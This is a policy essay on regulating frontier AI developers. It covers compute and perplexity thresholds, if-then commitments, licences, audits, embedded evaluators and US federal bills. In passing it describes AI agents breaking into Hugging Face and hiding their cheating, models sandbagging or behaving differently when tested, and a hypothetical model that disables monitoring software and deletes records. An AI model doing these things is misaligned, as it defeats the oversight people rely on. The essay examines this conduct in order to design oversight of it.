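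The same uncertainty affects incident reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the break-in was reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. The Act might then not require a developer to tell the regulator about an escape as serious as OpenAI's.

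If the research exemption is as broad as some lawyers think, the EU will supervise a trial of sepsis software in two hospitals more closely than a test of whether thousands of AI agents can break into computer networks. Legislators had good reason to exempt research, because early experiments are usually harmless and paperwork would slow them down. They could keep the exemption for most research but withdraw it for tests of dangerous capabilities or for models that can act on outside systems.

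Even with this amendment, the exemption would be difficult to apply to a model that a laboratory uses every day to design its successor, because the model is both a subject of research and a working tool. Apollo Research acknowledges that uncertainties remain about general-purpose models in internal use. Until the Court of Justice or the legislature resolves them, a laboratory can plausibly argue that such a model has never left the research stage.

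## Deciding which AI systems a rule covers

A law that applied inside laboratories would still need to define which models it covers. If it covered all of them, a student training a small translation program would have the same duties as OpenAI. Legislators have mostly used a threshold of *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as one multiplication.

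### Compute thresholds in current law

Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 25,000 chips almost four months if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

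That Llama model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, beyond which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but below the American thresholds. The developer of a model above the EU threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results or number of users.

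SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

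California's technology department must review these definitions every year. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well by all three criteria. A developer has to plan its chips and training time in advance, and an inspector could compare the declared total with electricity use and computer logs.

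A compute threshold still depends on which operations it counts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading a huge training run might barely count toward the cap. California avoids this problem by counting all "integer or floating-point operations".

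### How fixed thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and expects the number of models above any fixed threshold to grow faster and faster. A law meant for a few leading companies may eventually cover many ordinary ones.

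Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It would drop below even the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

The true decline may be slower. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one method makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Repeatedly dividing by six may therefore exaggerate what a small developer can do.

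Legislators could respond by moving the threshold, but they would first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall as algorithms improve. California's review is supposed to keep the definition limited to the most advanced models, which could mean raising the threshold while models below it become more dangerous.

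Miotti's draft treaty took the danger-based approach. It would ban models above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Governments would meet at least once a year to revise both thresholds, which he expected to fall. A more recent draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also sets limits far below those in current law.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but efficiency would improve about 2.4-fold during a six-month objection period. California is less flexible. According to a State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered and replaced it with the yearly recommendations. The legislature therefore has to pass another bill each time the threshold needs to change.

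### Kaplan's disclosure

The American threshold may already be too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a note by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Anthropic told Mollick in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

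Counting the later stages of training does not change the result. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is enough. But it would have to publish transparency reports only for models above that threshold. If a model below it advanced the state of the art, Anthropic could lawfully release the model without a report, though it might choose to publish the same information anyway. A rival whose models all stayed just under the threshold would have no duties under the law.

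Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories use it for thousands of experiments and for final training runs. A threshold for a company's total research compute might cover a laboratory that trains efficient models, but regulators would have to separate research compute from the compute used to serve customers.

### Capability, company size and automated research

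A more direct approach is to regulate models by what they can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for Governor Newsom before SB 53 passed, favoured looking beyond compute. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, summarises the experts' objection that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad. A small model that helps people design malware deserves scrutiny, while a large one that only analyses business data may not.

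Capability tests come late, however, because a developer cannot fully test a model before training it. They can also be slow and inconclusive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. If two of 20 novices succeeded without the model and six of 20 with it, the success rate would have tripled, but a difference that large would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time if the model had no effect.

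A low score may also mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or that the model deliberately did badly. The foundation Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. A rule based on tests would therefore need to specify what happens when the result is uncertain. Treating an uncertain result as a pass rewards weak testing, but treating it as a failure could delay a harmless product for months.

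Company size is much easier to check, because accountants already audit revenue. A revenue threshold also spares small firms from paperwork they can't afford. But revenue measures past sales, and a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

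The share of research that AI does may be the most relevant measure for recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, a state report recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such a cap would require a way to measure recursive self-improvement.

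The share of research done by AI is a poor guide to how fast the research goes. Suppose AI completes its tasks almost instantly and people do the rest one after another at their old pace. Research then goes twice as fast if AI does 50% of the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%, so the small rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten. Actual gains would be smaller because real AI systems need time and computing power. A regulator would do better to measure the speed-up itself, but most of the data is available only to the laboratory.

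### Perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using *perplexity*, a measure that developers already use in their research. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

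Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit accounts for better algorithms. If a new method lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a sixth of the compute, the limit still applies to the model. Developers can also use smaller training runs to forecast a planned model's loss, so they would often know in advance whether it was likely to reach the limit.

Jakub Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In natural logarithms, those rates mean that perplexity fell about 2% a year at first and about 14% a year later. A compute threshold could easily miss such a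 change if better methods were the main cause.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but identified several limitations. OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in 100. The first treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 100. The second splits it into two tokens with a probability of one in ten each, so its perplexity is 10, although its prediction is no better. Measuring perplexity per character would solve this problem, but developers would still need a common test text that no model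 had seen in training. An AI safety institute could keep such a text secret.

More seriously, perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. Kaplan makes the same objection using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

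Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o scores 127 on that internal index and o3 scores 149, although their pretraining losses are about the same. Kaplan's most awkward example, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A limit that tightened gradually would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

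Kaplan also warns that developers could easily evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. An honest developer might respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

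Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gained ten points a year, models under a cap might still gain about five. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. Companies under a real cap would presumably try harder to improve whatever it didn't restrict, so the slowdown might be smaller.

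Nobody knows which perplexity would be dangerous, either. OpenAI now calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how it compares with a person at running a laboratory or breaking into a bank. It is therefore more useful as an early warning of fast progress than as the only test in a law. Kaplan would track it along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

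### Three models under six rules

The tests can give very different answers. Imagine three models:

- **Model A** used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and predicts text extremely well, but it has had little reinforcement learning and is poor at hacking.
- **Model B** used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, can break into well-defended networks and does most of its developer's research.
- **Model C** used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is as good at hacking as Model B, but its developer does not use it for research.

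The developers of A and B have billions of dollars in revenue, while C comes from a start-up with none.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| High score on a hacking test | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
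| AI does most of the research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Perplexity below a set limit | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the hacking test covers both dangerous models and leaves out the harmless one. But it works only if somebody requires the start-up to run it, and the start-up's size wouldn't attract a regulator's attention.

Legislators can combine criteria. SB 53's strictest duties require both high compute and high revenue, so a developer avoids them by falling short on either. A law that applied when a developer met *any* of several criteria would be harder to avoid but would cover more harmless firms. As a compromise, a law could use a low compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, to decide who must run capability tests, and reserve expensive duties for models that do dangerously well on those tests. All three models would then be tested, but only B and C would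 need further safeguards.

### If-then commitments

Under an *if-then commitment*, a developer or government promises to have a particular safeguard in place if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, a company might promise not to use a model that can help novices make biological weapons until it has protected the model against theft by foreign intelligence services. Pachocki's proposal has a similar structure. According to Kaplan, laboratories would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

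Open Philanthropy notes that this approach suits people with very different expectations about AI. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away can accept a strict safeguard, because it imposes little burden until a model needs it. This may help explain why 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Agreement reached this easily can also be fragile, since a company may find the safeguard much less acceptable once it becomes a real burden and a rival is close behind.

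The trigger has to be set below the dangerous level of capability, because capabilities grow between tests. If a capability doubles every four months and the company tests every six, the capability can grow 2.8-fold between tests. The company should therefore set its trigger at about a third of the dangerous level, or lower if the safeguard takes time to build. It could also test more often, but each test costs money and may delay research.

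Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes a sufficient speed-up or expects one. In June 2026 the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

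Waiting for proof would have been safer for Anthropic's commercial interests but worse as a precaution, because a laboratory that has already sped up its research has less time to prepare. However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic published a forecast that triggered its own policy, but another company with the same data could have forecast slower progress and carried on. A law could leave companies less discretion by specifying in advance how to make the forecast. For example, it could require the safeguard whenever the trend across a developer's last three models would cross the threshold within six months.

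## Licences, audits and outside evaluators

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, judged when it had crossed that threshold and chose what to do next. A law could give some of those decisions to outsiders through disclosure, audits, licences or liability.

| Tool | Who decides | When | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer, though the public can react | Usually at release | A penalty for missing or false information, but not for a dangerous model |
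| Audit | An outside examiner gives an opinion; the developer normally still decides | At set times or continuously | A critical report, perhaps with a demand for repairs |
| Licence | A government agency | Before the licensed activity | The activity is unlawful |
| Liability | A court | After harm | The developer pays compensation |

### One model under four systems

Suppose a company finishes training a model in April, lets its staff use it from May and plans to release it in September. In June its testers find that the model switched off the company's monitoring software in four of 2,000 tasks.

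Under a disclosure law, the company describes the finding in a public report and releases the model on schedule. Customers may hesitate and journalists may ask questions, but the company has done everything the law requires.

With an audit, an outside examiner reads the test records in July and notices that nearly all the tasks were short. She runs 500 long tasks, and the model switches off the monitor in 15 of them, or 3%, compared with the company's figure of 0.2%. The directors now know much more about the danger, but they can still approve the release.

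A licensing agency could refuse permission until the company fixed the fault, which might postpone the release to December. If the licence covered only public release, staff could keep using the model in the meantime. If it covered training, the company would have needed permission before April, when there was no finished model to test.

If liability is the only constraint, the company makes its own decision in September. In November the model disables a customer's monitoring software and deletes another firm's records, and that firm sues. The risk of having to pay compensation may have made the company more careful in September, but a court can order it only after the damage has happened.

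### Disclosure in California and New York, enforcement in Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also protect employees who raise concerns and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts somebody in imminent danger. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

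New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law, as enacted in 2025, required government approval before a model's release.

A safety framework that a developer writes for itself may commit it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most wrote that they "may consider" significant steps such as a pause, which does not commit them to taking those steps.

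Incident reporting also has gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws mostly define a critical safety incident as one that causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether California law required anyone to report it would probably depend on whether the agents' attempts to hide their cheating counted as deception.

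The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed extending disclosure to the research process, so that companies would report how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate their models, either itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. It can then require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum penalty of $1 million.

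Even so, the EU system lets developers release a model without a licence or other prior approval, and the Commission has to find any problems afterwards.

### The White House accord

At federal level, the United States relies on promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

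1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

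Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but bank supervisors can also inspect and punish them. The accord creates no new legal duties, and its fourth layer sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board. The directors could legally break their promise and release a model despite a critical audit.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

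The administration has since made the third layer more specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December its Super Intelligence Task Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A developer starting from nothing could sign a contract in under four weeks, but the auditor would hardly have begun work by the deadline.

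### Federal review before release

The accord exists alongside the testing programme that Trump created by executive order in June. An earlier draft of that order gave the government 90 days to examine a model. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Trump delayed signing after industry objections, including from Sacks, and that the final version allows 30 days. In early August, officials went through the details with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The threshold for including a model in the programme is classified, according to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*.

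According to Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the official fact sheet said the order was not mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting of any kind. But the newsletter Hyperdimensional has described the programme as licensing in practice, and Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

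If they are right, developers now face licensing without the usual protections. An ordinary licensing law sets out what an applicant has to prove, how long the agency may take and where to appeal. When the threshold is secret and the request is informal, companies have none of this information, and the public cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike. Opponents of licensing might therefore prefer a formal system to the present one.

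### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had written three substantial bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues identify the main differences between the bills.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
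|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Testers | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Requires government approval | Requires the model to meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block it |

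An *independent verification organisation* is a private body that the government authorises to audit or test AI developers. Such bodies would let the government draw on expertise it lacks, while the SAFE AI Act would give officials direct access to the evidence. Evaluators would test models before a company deployed them internally, so the Act would cover use by staff, which a release licence misses. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

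The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This closely fits cases like the Hugging Face break-in, whose victim had no contract with the developer. The act's sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to a press release from Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

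The Commerce Secretary would get those emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, routine testing would begin in January 2029. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would lack the routine test results that show when to do so.

Any bill that the current Congress leaves unfinished lapses in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said the administration would veto whatever Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each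 house, so a safety law probably needs substantial Republican support. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act is bipartisan, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

### Anthropic's proposals and its leaked bill

Some of the strongest ideas in these bills resemble proposals from Anthropic, a company the bills would regulate. In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Anthropic's framework that month would have required developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

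In October, however, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

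The department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would have decided every question without deferring to officials or evaluators, and it would have had to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

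Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's fear of a hostile government. The fear has some basis, since the administration had already targeted the company, and an official with unrestricted power to block models could use it to punish a critic. But requiring a court case before any order would also protect a reckless developer until the case ended. Congress could instead let the regulator halt a model immediately and give the developer a quick appeal, much as aviation officials can ground an aircraft first and defend the decision in court later.

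Hashim acknowledges that the leaked draft had better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Amodei's essay of 30 November is much closer to the congressional bills. He proposed that companies assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and that they disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would run mandatory tests covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national-security risks. Officials could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release, but only through a defined administrative process that guards against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

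Amodei wanted compulsory access for outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development. He argued that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because one company that defects can endanger the public even if the others are careful. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The October draft gives critics a reason to wait for the legislative text before praising the principles.

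### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. Traditional evaluators test a nearly finished model from outside, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the final model also learn little about the company's monitoring and procedures, and the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

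Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it works as an embedded evaluator. Its example is still a good one, because the more capable model in the break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Access does not guarantee useful findings, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around verifying or refuting a developer's specific safety claims. Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally. An evaluator could compare the agents that the company's servers started last week with the monitoring records. If the servers started 10,000 agents and the monitor recorded 9,400, the claim is false, and the evaluator can investigate the 600 unmonitored agents, which a general tour of the company would probably have missed.

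GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. It also calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating urgent concerns. Escalation matters because an evaluator who discovers an escaping model cannot wait for the next report. A law could require her to alert the regulator within hours, while a private contract might allow her to tell only the company.

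In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and in November he wrote that the company had started working with them. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that they had less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. A legal duty to admit evaluators would need to define their access, for instance by listing the records, staff and systems they may reach without asking permission each time.

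### Regulatory markets and private governance

The verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills resemble the private regulators described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The paper proposed that governments license these regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate. The regulators would write the detailed rules, compete for customers and revise their methods as the technology changed. A regulator that failed to deliver the results would lose its licence.

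The proposal addresses regulatory lag because a private body can hire specialists and rewrite a test faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It works best when accidents are frequent enough to measure. With thousands of delivery robots on the streets, a government could soon tell which private regulator's customers were injuring more people.

Catastrophic AI risks offer much less feedback. Suppose the government will accept one disaster per 1,000 years of a developer's operation, but a bad private regulator allows one per 100. If that regulator oversees five developers for ten years, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will have a disaster, and the government may conclude that the regulator's oversight is excellent. Officials would have to judge the regulator by its methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

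Dean Ball, the policy analyst who writes Hyperdimensional, proposed a related scheme in 2025 that developers would join voluntarily. A government-authorised private body would set standards and check compliance, and developers that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Governments could withdraw authorisation from a body that did its job badly.

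The legal protection gives companies a reason to join without a mandate, but it weakens liability as a safeguard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, to give a developer's other obligations consequences. If Ball's private body missed a fault, people harmed by it might be unable to sue the developer. A narrower protection could reduce punitive damages for companies that comply and still let victims recover their losses.

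Under the bills, the government would keep the power to block a model, so verification organisations would have less authority than Clark and Hadfield's private regulators. The revised FRONTIER Act also lacks binding standards for the results verifiers should aim for, so two competent organisations could examine the same model and reach different conclusions because one tolerated more risk.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

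Competition between auditors can lower the quality of audits. After reading Anthropic's leaked draft, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Auditors may also be lenient with a developer that pays them and can replace them the next year.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions to limit this influence. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and companies should employ several organisations with different expertise. These are sensible minimum conditions, but a developer can still decline to renew the contract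 of an evaluator who was too critical, and an evaluator with only five possible customers will be aware of that risk.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a field experiment that changed this arrangement for some factories. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

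The improvement might be smaller for AI audits, because they lack a simple instrument for repeating a measurement. But the conflict of interest is the same, and a central fund could remove much of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with one institution to accredit and fund AI evaluators. Developers could pay for it through a levy without choosing their own evaluators.

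Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes how AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditor independence would not solve this technical problem, because an honest auditor with a weak test can still approve a dangerous model. Audit reports should therefore state what the auditor could not test, so that regulators do not treat missing evidence as a pass.

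### Costs, public budgets and trade secrets

Licences and audits have fixed costs that favour large companies. A $5 million audit equals 10% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Large developers may welcome licensing for this reason. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

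Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would remove most of small companies' disadvantage without exempting them from tests. Delay is harder to share fairly, because a large company can earn money from its existing products while it waits for a decision, but a start-up may run out of money. A statutory deadline would help if the regulator had enough staff to meet it.

Public testing bodies began with very different resources. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the US institute that CAISI later replaced. The sums cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the American figure was small for a body that might decide when the world's most advanced models could go on sale. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal check on releases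 would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

Government testing of frontier models would need a modest budget. Suppose five companies each release four frontier models a year, and each model occupies ten government testers for six weeks. That is 1,200 weeks of work, or about 26 full-time staff. Permanently placing another ten evaluators in each company would bring the total to 76. At $400,000 each for salary and overheads, they would cost about $30 million a year, excluding computing. This is three times the American institute's initial funding but only 0.06% of the revenue of one developer that earns $50 billion. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are so few developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

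Government funding alone may not attract enough evaluators, because AI companies can offer far higher pay. Government evaluators might also hope to work for the companies later, which would recreate part of the conflict of interest in private audits. A waiting period before such moves would reduce that conflict but make recruitment even harder.

Developers also worry that outsiders will reveal their methods or make their models easier to steal. GovAI notes that embedded evaluation can reduce the risk of theft, because evaluators work under the developer's security controls and need not take copies away. Confidentiality becomes a problem when a company uses it to remove embarrassing findings from a public report. The evaluator could give the regulator the full report, publish a shorter version and let the regulator settle disputes about what to leave out. Evaluators would need to be free to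 say publicly that a dispute existed.

### Federal law and the states

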